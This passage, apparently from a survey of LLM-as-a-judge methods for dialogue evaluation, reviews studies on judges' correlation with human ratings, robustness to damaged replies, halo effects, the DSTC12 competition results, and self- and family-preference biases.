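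The results suggest that using GPT-4's ratings as the reference favored ChatGPT. On the five dialogue sets that GPT-4 rated, ChatGPT's average correlation with the ratings was about 0.09 higher than Tulu's. On FED, which people rated, it was 0.03 higher. The pattern was similar for the specificity of replies. ChatGPT's scores had an average correlation of about 0.61 with GPT-4's ratings on five sets, but 0.41 with people's ratings on FED. These comparisons are imperfect because the conversations differ.

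*xDial-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, used the same six dialogue sets but kept the original human ratings. It reports an average correlation of 0.419 for ChatGPT's coherence scores in English, compared with 0.724 in the study that used GPT-4's ratings. The prompts and the number of dialogues also differed, so the use of GPT-4's ratings isn't the only possible cause of the gap. Neither figure is a good estimate of ChatGPT's agreement with careful raters, because noise in the human ratings probably lowers the first and tendencies that the two OpenAI models share probably raise the second.

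Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-4's ratings against people's on FED. They ranked the LLMs once using GPT-4's ratings and once using people's, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.85 for every aspect except the specificity of replies, where it was 0.55. This is good evidence that GPT-4's ratings can separate useful judges from useless ones. It is weaker evidence about the order of the best few, because models as different as LLaMA-7B and ChatGPT are easy to rank roughly. Specificity is also the aspect for which GPT-4 supplied the ratings on five of the six reply sets.

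### Results with human ratings only

The most reliable part of the study compares GPT-4 and the five best other models using human ratings alone:

| Aspect | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Tulu-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies: relevance | 0.704 | 0.576 | 0.544 |
| Replies: specificity | 0.342 | 0.408 | 0.193 |
| Replies: interestingness | 0.538 | 0.446 | 0.254 |
| Replies: understandability | 0.558 | 0.424 | 0.324 |
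| Replies: overall | 0.677 | 0.542 | 0.488 |
| Dialogues: coherence | 0.760 | 0.650 | 0.668 |
| Dialogues: engagingness | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| Dialogues: diversity | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.414 |
| Dialogues: informativeness | 0.620 | 0.570 | 0.584 |
| Dialogues: overall | 0.744 | 0.715 | 0.681 |

GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT on the overall quality of replies is the firmest result, because it is based on about 3,900 replies across all six reply sets. The dialogue figures come only from FED's 125 conversations. If the two models' scores correlate at 0.6, the Williams test gives a t of about 2.2 for GPT-4's lead on dialogue coherence but only 0.6 for its lead on overall dialogue quality. Tulu, a model anyone could download, was slightly ahead of ChatGPT on coherence and informativeness, but those gaps could easily be due to chance.

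GPT-4 agreed with people least on specificity and diversity. The low agreement on diversity may be partly because FED's raters agreed with one another somewhat less on it than on most other aspects of the dialogues. Similarly, in their ratings of model answers, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges correlated better with people on aspects where people agreed more with one another, such as completeness and helpfulness. Rater disagreement doesn't explain the result for specificity, where agreement between FED's raters was above 0.7, so the models' ratings seem to reflect a different sense of "specific".

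### Averaging several scores

Zhang and colleagues also tried two kinds of ensemble, which combine several scores into one. The first averages a model's scores for the four separate aspects and uses the result as its score for overall quality. These are the correlations with overall ratings:

| Model | Replies, asked directly | Replies, averaged | Dialogues, asked directly | Dialogues, averaged |
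|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.542 | 0.564 | 0.707 | 0.709 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.601 | 0.602 | 0.674 | 0.693 |
| Tulu-13B | 0.488 | 0.492 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Chimera-13B | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.563 | 0.680 |
| Baize-13B | 0.337 | 0.417 | 0.469 | 0.578 |
| WizardLM-13B | 0.314 | 0.408 | 0.632 | 0.598 |

Averaging helped Chimera and Baize a lot but barely changed the results for ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and Tulu. Zhang and colleagues point out that those three gave similar scores to different aspects, so averaging the four scores added little to any single one. The method requires no extra scoring when a developer already collects scores by aspect, but it can also make results worse, as it did for WizardLM on dialogues.

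The second kind of ensemble averages the scores of the three best open models for each aspect. It scored 0.643 on dialogues, almost the same as ChatGPT's 0.644, and 0.496 on replies, below ChatGPT's 0.554. The researchers chose the three models by their results on the same data, which inflates the ensemble's scores. The dialogue score also mostly measures agreement with GPT-4. On the overall quality of replies, where all the ratings are human, the ensemble scored 0.491 and Tulu alone scored 0.488.

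### Conversations translated into nine languages

The xDial-Eval benchmark extends this work beyond English. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated 14,930 rated replies from twelve English datasets and 8,691 rated dialogues from six datasets into Chinese, Spanish, German, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic and Russian. Each translation kept the rating of its English original. The tests covered only the relevance of replies and the coherence of dialogues.

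They then fine-tuned seven open models of about 7 billion parameters. The training data were 200,000 yes-or-no examples in the ten languages, made automatically from human conversations and damaged copies, much as UniEval's were. They also tested two smaller evaluators trained on similar data, PoE for replies and FineD-Eval for dialogues. The table shows average Pearson correlations with human ratings:

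| Evaluator | Replies, English | Replies, ten languages | Dialogues, English | Dialogues, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.471 | 0.424 | 0.419 | 0.376 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, before tuning | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.121 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, after tuning | 0.565 | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.386 |
| PoE or FineD-Eval | 0.464 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Tuned LLaMA-2-7B with PoE or FineD-Eval | 0.558 | 0.489 | 0.477 | 0.422 |

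The paper's best evaluator, shown in the last row of the table, averages the scores of the tuned LLaMA-2 and a small specialist model. It beat ChatGPT by 6.5 points on replies and 4.6 on dialogues, where a point is 0.01 of correlation with human ratings. Tuned LLaMA-2 alone beat ChatGPT by 4.1 points on replies and 1.0 on dialogues. Of the other six tuned models, only Baichuan-2 beat ChatGPT on replies, and none did on dialogues.

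Tuning greatly raised LLaMA-2's correlations but did little for some models that already followed instructions. Alpaca's average correlation on dialogues rose only from 0.336 to 0.339, and tuning on English examples alone lowered it to 0.291. PoE did about as well across the ten languages after training on English alone (0.439) as after training on all ten (0.431), because its underlying multilingual model applied what it learned in English to the other languages.

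Every evaluator in the table except untuned LLaMA-2 did better in English than on average across the ten languages. ChatGPT's correlation was lowest in Hindi for replies (0.346) and in Korean for dialogues (0.310). Bilingual speakers rated the translations 4.17 to 4.75 out of 5 on average, with Hindi lowest, so translation errors may explain part of the drop. Translation can also make a reply better or worse without changing its human rating. Translated American chats also differ from what people in Seoul, for example, would write. MEDAL, a benchmark covered in a later section, avoids this limitation by generating conversations in several languages.

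### Whether a judge notices bad replies

A judge's correlation with human ratings reflects only the kinds of mistake that occur in the rated conversations. If no chatbot in the set repeats the user's question back, the correlation can't show how the judge would score one that does. Researchers test how a judge handles other mistakes by adding them to good replies and checking whether the scores fall.

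Zhang and colleagues damaged replies in seven ways and dialogues in another seven. With q for a model's score of the original, p for its score of the damaged copy, and θ for a required margin between 0.1 and 0.3:

detection rate = share of pairs with q − p > θ

| Damage | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Tulu-13B | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply taken from elsewhere | 62.3% | 39.1% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
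| Reply contradicts the conversation | 52.9% | 10.2% | 52.3% | 52.9% |
| Part of the reply repeated | 12.7% | 13.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% |
| Dialogue in random order | 44.0% | 53.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Speaker contradicts themselves | 36.5% | 7.5% | 64.5% | 53.5% |
| Chatbot gives only generic replies (engagingness) | 29.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 62.0% |
| Average, all reply tests | 40.1% | 22.5% | 25.8% | 25.7% |
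| Average, all dialogue tests | 34.9% | 22.2% | 22.8% | 38.6% |

ChatGPT had the highest average correlation of the 30 models at both levels, but its detection rates were among the lowest in this table. LLaMA-2-Chat-13B detected the most damage in dialogues, although its average correlation there was only 0.522. Correlation would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a judge to catch contradictions.

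The absolute rates are harder to interpret. A judge that ranks the two versions correctly still counts as having missed the damage if it lowers its score by less than the margin. Baize's rate was zero for six of the eight dialogue results, more likely because its scores changed little than because it scored shuffled conversations higher. The open models produced probabilities and the closed ones 1–5 ratings, so a fixed margin may also be harder to reach with one kind of score than with the other. Most of the dialogue tests also reuse the same 40 FED conversations, each damaged five times, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate conversations would.

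ChatGPT rewrote the dialogues for four of the seven kinds of damage, and it detected at most 14.5% of those. It may have scored its own wording too generously, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it did no better on self-contradictions, which people had written.

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, avoided the margin by asking only which reply scored higher. One of their examples is a conversation between two thirsty people that ends with "What did you want to drink?" The good reply is "I was thinking about getting a soda." They made up to 20 bad replies to each conversation, of four kinds:

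- **Speaker tags:** the good reply with a label such as "user:" in front.
- **Static replies:** a fixed phrase such as "Hello" or "I don't know, what do you think?"
- **Broken grammar:** the good reply with its words jumbled, repeated or removed, or without punctuation.
- **Repeated context:** the previous speaker's question, alone or in front of the good reply. For Topical-Chat they also used the provided fact as a reply.

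The next table shows how often the bad reply won on everyday conversations from DailyDialog. Ties appear to count as wins for the bad reply. "Direct" means the evaluator used the model's rating as given, and "weighted" means it weighted the possible ratings by their probability, as G-Eval does. The second column gives Kendall's τ with people's overall ratings of ordinary replies.

| Evaluator | τ with people | Speaker tags | Static replies | Broken grammar | Repeated context |
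|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 0.562 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.526 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| Mixtral, direct | 0.514 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 0.508 | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.488 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| UniEval | 0.349 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |

Direct scoring agreed with people slightly better than weighted scoring, but it failed to penalise speaker tags far more often. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to ties, because the tagged reply often got the same score as the original. Adding a speaker tag is a mild error, since it leaves the words of the reply unchanged, and nobody checked how much people would mark it down. Missing punctuation also often went unpenalised, but it is normal in a text chat.

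The evaluators differed most on replies that repeat the other speaker's question, which is a real failure. UniEval often gave the copied line a very high score. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that evaluators learn this when their training examples of irrelevant replies come from other conversations, so that any line from the right conversation looks relevant. On Topical-Chat, where replies are about three times as long, UniEval's failure rate for repeated context fell to 4%, while GPT-3.5's with direct scoring was still 40%. A developer who had tested UniEval only on Topical-Chat would have missed the problem, and a chatbot trained to maximize UniEval's scores could have learned to repeat what its users say.

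Correlation with human ratings is a poor guide to such failures, as two versions of GPT-4 show. On DailyDialog, the preview version from January 2024 had a τ of 0.560, and GPT-4o from May 2024 had 0.562. With "user:" in front of the good reply, the older version failed to prefer the original 86% of the time and the newer one 39%.

### Separate aspects or one general impression

An LLM judge may detect a fault in a reply but lower every score, whatever the fault. Zhang and colleagues measured how each model's scores for different aspects of FED's whole dialogues correlated with one another. For PaLM 2 and Tulu, some pairs of aspects correlated above 0.90, so the second score added almost no information to the first. Tulu's scores were this similar even though it answered a separate question for each aspect. PaLM 2 gave all its ratings in one answer, which might have encouraged similar scores.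 ChatGPT's pattern of correlations was the closest to that of the human ratings.

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied whether LLM judges confuse one quality with another when rating summaries and other texts. GPT-3.5's scores for four aspects of news summaries mostly correlated with one another much more than the experts' scores did. Its scores for one aspect could match the experts' ratings of a different aspect better than their ratings of the same one. Its written explanations showed why. When it graded fluency, for example, it also commented on other qualities.

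The researchers then wrote definitions of eleven aspects, to rule out vague wording as the cause, and designed 18 kinds of damage that should each affect only some of them. Spelling mistakes, for instance, should lower the score for grammar but not for informativeness. For each aspect i and kind of damage j they computed:

Δᵢⱼ = average of (score of the original on i − score of the damaged text on i)

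A judge that separates aspects gives clearly lower scores on the aspects the damage affects and barely changes its other scores (Δ near zero). Hu and colleagues found that all the models they tested, including GPT-4, confused some aspects with others.

High correlations between aspects don't by themselves prove that a judge confuses them, because good replies tend to be good in several ways. Comparing these correlations with people's is also unfair, because noisier scores correlate less. Suppose two aspects truly correlate at 0.8. Human scores with a reliability of 0.7 will correlate at about 0.56, while a judge's averaged scores with a reliability of 0.95 will correlate at 0.76, even if the judge separates the aspects as well as people do. Hu and colleagues' damage test avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on correlations between aspects.

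*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo effects in essay scoring by the correlation that remained after statistically removing the overlap that real differences in writing ability would cause. This correlation averaged 0.264 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Four judges were above the highest comparable human value, 0.26, and eight were below it. When judges and trained people scored the same traits under the same statistical model, there was no credible evidence that the judges had more halo. The paper leaves the question unresolved because the same human raters' values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

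*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 health conversations and reversed the criterion in the judge's instructions, keeping the conversation and reply the same. A judge that applies the criterion should then reverse its verdict. The judge did this for 16.8% of replies written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another, whereas random verdicts would have changed half the time. Reversed medical criteria can reward bad advice, which a model may resist, so the effect could be smaller for ordinary aspects such as specificity. Still, the result suggests that a judge's verdict can depend more on its general view of a reply than on the criterion it was given.

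### Rechecks on current judges

Newer studies have retested some of these findings, though seldom on the same conversations. Closed models still lead, but by less than before. Among the 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested in 2025 on answers to factual questions, the open model Llama-3-70B had the highest correlation with human judgments, at 0.880. The closed model GPT-4.5 had 0.874, so neither had a clear advantage on that task.

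*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) compared 21 judges on pairs of conversations about research papers, medical texts and company reports. One conversation in each pair had a single planted flaw, such as a made-up answer or a forgotten instruction. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and closed models led overall, but the open models Kimi K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B beat several closed ones. Gemma cost less than a tenth as much per comparison as Gemini.

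This test measures whether judges find known flaws, not whether they agree with people's ratings. It also shares a weakness with the 2023 study, because one of the judges helped create the standard. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations, and it came second as a judge. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Helping to create the standard can raise a model several places, so that model's result is the least reliable.

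Weaker judges still confuse types of fault. Of the seven types, the weakest judges assigned too many flaws to "evasion", exceeding its true share by up to 41.6 percentage points, and too few to needless refusals and failures to ask for clarification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share for each type was within two points of the true one. Better prompts didn't make up for a weaker judge. Opus 4.7 remained less accurate than the older Opus 4.6 after four prompt rewrites, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

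Other findings have had less follow-up. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes tests that deliberately damage answers and work across languages. One pads an answer with repeated sentences to detect judges that reward length. The evidence for gains from averaging aspect scores, and from tuning small models on translated conversations, still comes mainly from the 2023 experiments. Those gains were largest for models that were initially poor judges, so a developer using a current model shouldn't expect the same improvement.

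## Old test conversations and modern chatbots

Most of the correlations reported so far were measured on replies written before ChatGPT. A judge that can tell Mitsuku from a person may still miss what is wrong with a current chatbot's reply, because current chatbots make fewer and less obvious mistakes. In tests on newer text, judges' scores have correlated weakly with human ratings, but some of those tests are flawed too.

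### The case against the old benchmarks

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso argue in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) that the standard rating sets no longer test a judge properly. One of their examples is a FED conversation in which one speaker is chatting with clients on the internet and the other asks what kind of service they provide. The chatbot Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?" Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model given the same opening, replied that it was offering technical support. GPT-4 gave both replies 5 for fluency, but for relevance it gave Mitsuku's reply 2 and Llama's 5.

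Many of the rated replies come from weak systems, so a judge can do well by spotting text that is ungrammatical or off topic. Current chatbots seldom make those mistakes, so ratings of fluency and relevance are nearly useless for telling them apart. These chatbots still contradict themselves and violate common sense, and Mendonça and colleagues say that older rating instructions let such replies score too well. They also criticize the test sets for being almost entirely in English or translated from it.

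The complaint about instructions is only partly fair, because Mehri and Eskenazi asked FED's raters whether whole dialogues were coherent and consistent, so that set covers contradictions. Testing the other claims requires newer conversations.

### A hundred dialogues by GPT-3.5

Mendonça and colleagues took 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection of everyday conversations written by GPT-3.5. Three members of their lab, including two of the authors, marked separately whether each dialogue was fluent, coherent, and sensible, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Several LLM judges then graded the same dialogues.

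The raters found no fluency faults, but they judged 12 dialogues incoherent. In one, a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then reassures their partner that "it's not like we're moving to different countries". The raters gave this dialogue an overall score of 2, and GPT-4 gave it 5.

Given the same instructions as the raters, GPT-4 labeled six dialogues incoherent, two of them correctly. GPT-3.5 labeled only one incoherent, and it was correct. GPT-3.5 still had the higher correlation with the raters, at 0.272 against 0.166, because it raised no false alarms. No other judge or prompt did better, so the study's highest correlation for coherence came from a judge that found only one of the 12 incoherent dialogues.

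For overall quality, the highest correlation was 0.381, from GPT-4 with LLM-Eval's prompt. Mendonça and colleagues contrast this with the 0.71 that LLM-Eval reported on FED's whole dialogues. The 95% interval for 0.381 is about 0.19 to 0.54, so the drop is probably not due to chance.

Disagreement among the raters explains only a small part of why LLM judges agree less with humans on SODA than on FED. Each rater's overall scores correlated at 0.74 with the average, which apparently included that rater's own scores. If so, any two raters' scores correlated at about 0.33, and the highest correlation a judge could reach was about 0.77. SODA's narrower range of quality is a more likely cause, because most of its dialogues are good while FED's vary widely.

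The missed contradictions are better evidence against the judges, because a narrow range of quality doesn't explain why they missed ten of the twelve. But twelve is a small sample, and the raters agreed even less about coherence than about overall quality, so some of the twelve may be debatable.

Some of the judges' apparent errors are debatable too. In one dialogue, someone wants to patent a catalytic converter they have invented. GPT-4 marked the dialogue down because catalytic converters already exist. Mendonça and colleagues count this as a mistake because the raters were judging common sense, not technical knowledge, but a developer might want a judge to notice the problem.

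The experiment supports the claim about fluency, at least in English, since finding no faults in 100 dialogues suggests that fewer than 3% of such dialogues have any. It doesn't test the claim about relevance, because the raters didn't score it. It also doesn't show how judges handle conversations with real users, because GPT-3.5 wrote both speakers' lines and the dialogues average only four turns. The judges were Meta's Llama 3 and GPT models from 2023 and early 2024, so current judges may do better.

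### Students and six chatbots

A 2025 competition, the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12), used longer conversations with real users. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 120 conversations from late 2024. Undergraduates chatted for about 15 turns with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama-3-70B, Cohere's Command R+ or Mistral Nemo. The organisers assigned the chatbot and topic at random. Topics included finding an apartment and getting help with turning in homework late. Afterwards the students filled in a survey covering ten aspects.

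Competitors could use only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. Two teams took part, and the organisers supplied a baseline, which was Llama-3-8B with one prompt for all ten aspects. These are the Spearman correlations with the survey ratings:

| Aspect | Baseline | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
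| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| **Mean, ignoring signs** | 0.168 | 0.150 | 0.136 |
| **Mean, keeping signs** | 0.122 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The official score was the mean absolute correlation. The baseline won with 0.1681, followed by Team 1 and then Team 2. Because this score ignores signs, it gives an evaluator credit for ranking conversations backwards. Team 1's −0.22 on skill counted as much as +0.22 would have. With the signs kept, the baseline still wins, but Team 2 beats Team 1.

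Team 1's paper, *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, reports the same negative signs for the baseline and the team's entry. Among the team's other systems, a small classifier had correlations that averaged 0.14 in absolute value but only 0.01 with their signs kept. The paper describes it as the best on relevance, where its correlation was −0.28. A regression model with about 400 million parameters averaged about 0.126 with signs kept, level with the baseline and twice as high as the team's official entry. The team had tuned its systems for positive correlations, while the competition ranked them on absolute values.

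Ignoring the signs of correlations can also make random scoring look skilful. With 120 conversations, an evaluator that scored at random would have an expected mean absolute correlation of about 0.07, whereas its expected mean correlation would be zero if the signs were kept.

The organisers suggest that some participants may have reverse-coded aspects, for example by giving repetitive chatbots high scores for non-repetition. Taking the absolute value of each correlation would avoid penalising that mistake. But the organisers' own baseline also has negative correlations, even though its prompt specifies high scores for chatbots that seem trustworthy or skilled. All three evaluators also have positive correlations for non-repetition, which would be the easiest aspect to reverse because the survey question was about how repetitive the chatbot was.

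Skill is negative for all three, so the survey scores for that aspect might be reversed. Changing the sign for skill alone would give means of 0.141, 0.105 and 0.112, which still puts Team 2 ahead of Team 1.

Chance probably explains many of the negative values. The baseline's prompt defined skill and talent in almost the same words, but its correlations were −0.10 for one and 0.10 for the other. With 120 ratings, a correlation has to be at least about 0.18 from zero to be statistically significant. Only ten of the 30 correlations in the table are significant, although the overview describes most of the 30 that way.

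Some of the evaluators also used different criteria from the students. The organisers defined proactivity as moving the conversation along different topics, while the baseline was prompted to judge whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs. For curiosity, the students rated how much the chatbot tried to get to know them, while the baseline's prompt was about exploring the topic further.

Each conversation had only one rater, which limits how well any judge's scores can correlate with the ratings. If a single rating had a reliability of 0.3, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.55. The raters' identity is also unclear. The overview describes students rating their own conversations, but Team 1 understood from the organisers that the raters were crowdworkers or lab members. This matters because users' ratings can be harder to predict than outsiders'.

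The organisers found it strange that all the automatic evaluators favoured Mistral relative to the other chatbots, while people ranked it significantly lower. They think this is probably why correlations fell so much between the development data and the test set. That is plausible, because the correlations pool conversations with all six chatbots, but the overview doesn't give the item-level correlations that could test it. In its paper, Team 1 instead attributes the drop to overfitting and differences in the rating scales.

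Despite these problems, the competition gives some reason to keep relevance. A small judge reached 0.23 on it with chatbots from late 2024, so the students' relevance ratings still contained some information. The low averages are weaker evidence about LLM judges in general, because the size limit excluded the models that usually agree best with people.

### Replies compared with a scriptwriter's

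Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, tested judges on replies from much newer models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Their dataset, UPHELD, starts from about 800 conversations by professional writers, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. The researchers stopped each conversation before an assistant's turn and had a model write that turn. Five people then compared the model's reply with the writer's original and rated:

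- **Content:** how far the two replies give the same information, from 1 to 5.
- **Style:** whether the same person could have written both, as 1, 3 or 5.
- **Reasonableness:** whether the model's reply is a reasonable way to continue, yes or no.

The next table gives correlations with the content ratings. Embedding similarity represents each reply's meaning as a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. The last two columns use conversations from LLM Arena and the Topical-Chat corpus, with new GPT-4o replies and new ratings.

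| Evaluator | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, yes or no with explanation | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 with explanation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Linear regression on all the scores | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
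| Random forest on all the scores | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are weak evaluators of longer conversations. The content ratings can't support that conclusion, because they measure similarity to one human reply. Embedding similarity measures much the same thing, so it is no surprise that it does well.

A good reply can differ from the writer's. In one conversation, a user wants a trainer who is available on Thursdays. The writer's reply offers Allie and Marcelo, two names that no model could have guessed, while the model asks where the user is located. A rater gave the model's question 2 out of 5 for content but judged it reasonable. The same problem made reference-based metrics unsuitable for dialogue.

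Subasic and colleagues argue that the tasks in their conversations have fairly definite answers. To check, they had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 UPHELD turns and judge whether the two had similar content. GPT-4o judged 93% of the pairs similar, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But the check compared GPT-4o's replies only with each other, so it doesn't show how often a good reply would match the writer's.

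The rating instructions also required raters to give an unreadable reply a 3 for content, while a fluent reply with different information could get a 1. A judge that gave gibberish the lowest score would therefore agree less with the human raters.

The abstract calls the LLM judges reference-free, but the printed prompts include the writer's reply along with the conversation and the model's reply. The yes-or-no prompt with an explanation has the judge decide whether the "continuation", its label for the writer's reply, seems natural and human. It doesn't have the judge compare content, so its 0.23 is not a fair measure of how well an LLM can do that.

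Subasic and colleagues don't name the judge model, so we can't tell from their results whether a current judge would do better. Their table also mixes three coefficients without labeling them: Pearson's r for numerical scores, point-biserial correlation for yes-or-no scores, and Cramér's V for categories. Cramér's V has no sign, so a judge with its categories reversed would look as good as a correct one. By contrast, a yes-or-no judge is at a disadvantage, because even an ideal one would have a correlation of only about 0.87 if human scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5.

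The ranking also doesn't hold on every corpus. On Topical-Chat, the plain yes-or-no judge reached 0.57, well ahead of embedding similarity at 0.40.

The bottom two rows of the table are two versions of the researchers' "mixture of judges", which learns to predict human ratings from the scores of all the other evaluators. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best on UPHELD but worst or nearly worst on the other two sets, which means that much of what it learned was specific to UPHELD. Linear regression transferred far better, but on UPHELD it beat embedding similarity by only 0.01 on content. The mixture helped more with style, where the random forest scored 0.61 and the best single metrics scored 0.41.

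Grouping the replies by how many raters agreed gives a better view of the judges:

| Evaluator, content | All replies | Most common score | Majority | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

On the replies that all five raters scored the same, the yes-or-no judge did better than either overlap metric. For some evaluators, the figures for all replies are lower here than in the main results, and Subasic and colleagues don't explain why. The rise from all replies to the unanimous ones is also partly due to which replies are in the smaller set. People agreed most on random lines and rewordings of the writer's own reply, which the researchers had added as checks. Those are the easiest replies to tell apart, and a set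 with more of them has a wider range of scores.

The reasonableness ratings come closest to ordinary dialogue quality, because raters ignored the writer's reply. Every real model scored above 80% of the maximum, which supports Mendonça and colleagues' claim that basic suitability no longer distinguishes between chatbots. Because so few replies were unreasonable, most evaluators' correlations with these ratings were close to zero. A judge given the raters' own instructions reached only 0.08, but this is weak evidence about whether it can recognise an unreasonable reply.

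### Judges and text from their own family

When LLMs write the test conversations, the judge may be grading text that it or a related model wrote. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge overrates its own output, and family preference when it overrates output from related models, such as other versions of GPT.

A high score for its own text doesn't prove bias, because the text may be good. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the two with a regression on human ratings:

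judge's score = constant + leniency + β · human score + γ · own + λ · family + aspect effect + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. Leniency accounts for judges that score all answers high. γ is how much higher a judge scores its own answer than an equally good one from an unrelated model, and λ is the same difference for an answer from another model in its family.

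GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and judges from both companies overrated answers from other models in their family. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The biases were small, but so were the differences between good models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, roughly the size of the bias. For most judges the bias was larger on open-ended questions than on summaries, which is a reason to expect some bias in dialogue ratings.

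Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a way to measure family preference without human ratings. Judges from four open model families compared answers from the same four families, though no judge saw its own answers. Support is the average credit a family's answers get in these comparisons, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| Family | Own judge's support for it | Other judges' support for it | Own judge's support for other families |
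|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.486 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.486 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.501 |

The first two columns compare different judges on the same answers. By this comparison, all four families favour their own answers by 3 to 8 percentage points, and Qwen and Yi have the same lift of 0.076. Comparing the first and last columns instead makes Qwen look very biased, with a gap of 0.160, and Yi unbiased. This is misleading because Qwen wrote the best answers, which any fair judge would prefer.

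Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judges gave each token in answers from models in their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiarity is the cause. The models are from 2024. The judges were also unreliable, changing their verdict in 55% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

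Newer studies disagree about how widely LLM judges favour their own answers or those of their model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge rated its own family more harshly than other judges did.

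These studies mostly used single answers, so the size of the effect in long conversations is uncertain. The effect matters less when one model wrote every conversation, as GPT-3.5 did for SODA, because a constant bias doesn't affect correlation, though the judge may still call fewer of the dialogues incoherent. Family preference probably wasn't the main problem with SODA, because the Llama-3 judges did no better than the GPT judges on overall quality.

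When several chatbots are compared, the bias can change their ranking. It doesn't obviously explain DSTC12's odd result, since the evaluators that favoured Mistral included Llama and Qwen models but none from Mistral. Mistral's wording may have been easy for these models to predict, but the organisers didn't test this.

Developers can check for family preference in their own data by having judges from several families grade the same conversations. If one judge rates a related chatbot much higher than the others do, it may be showing family preference. Developers still need human ratings to see which judge is closer to what people think.

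## Ratings, fault labels and checklists

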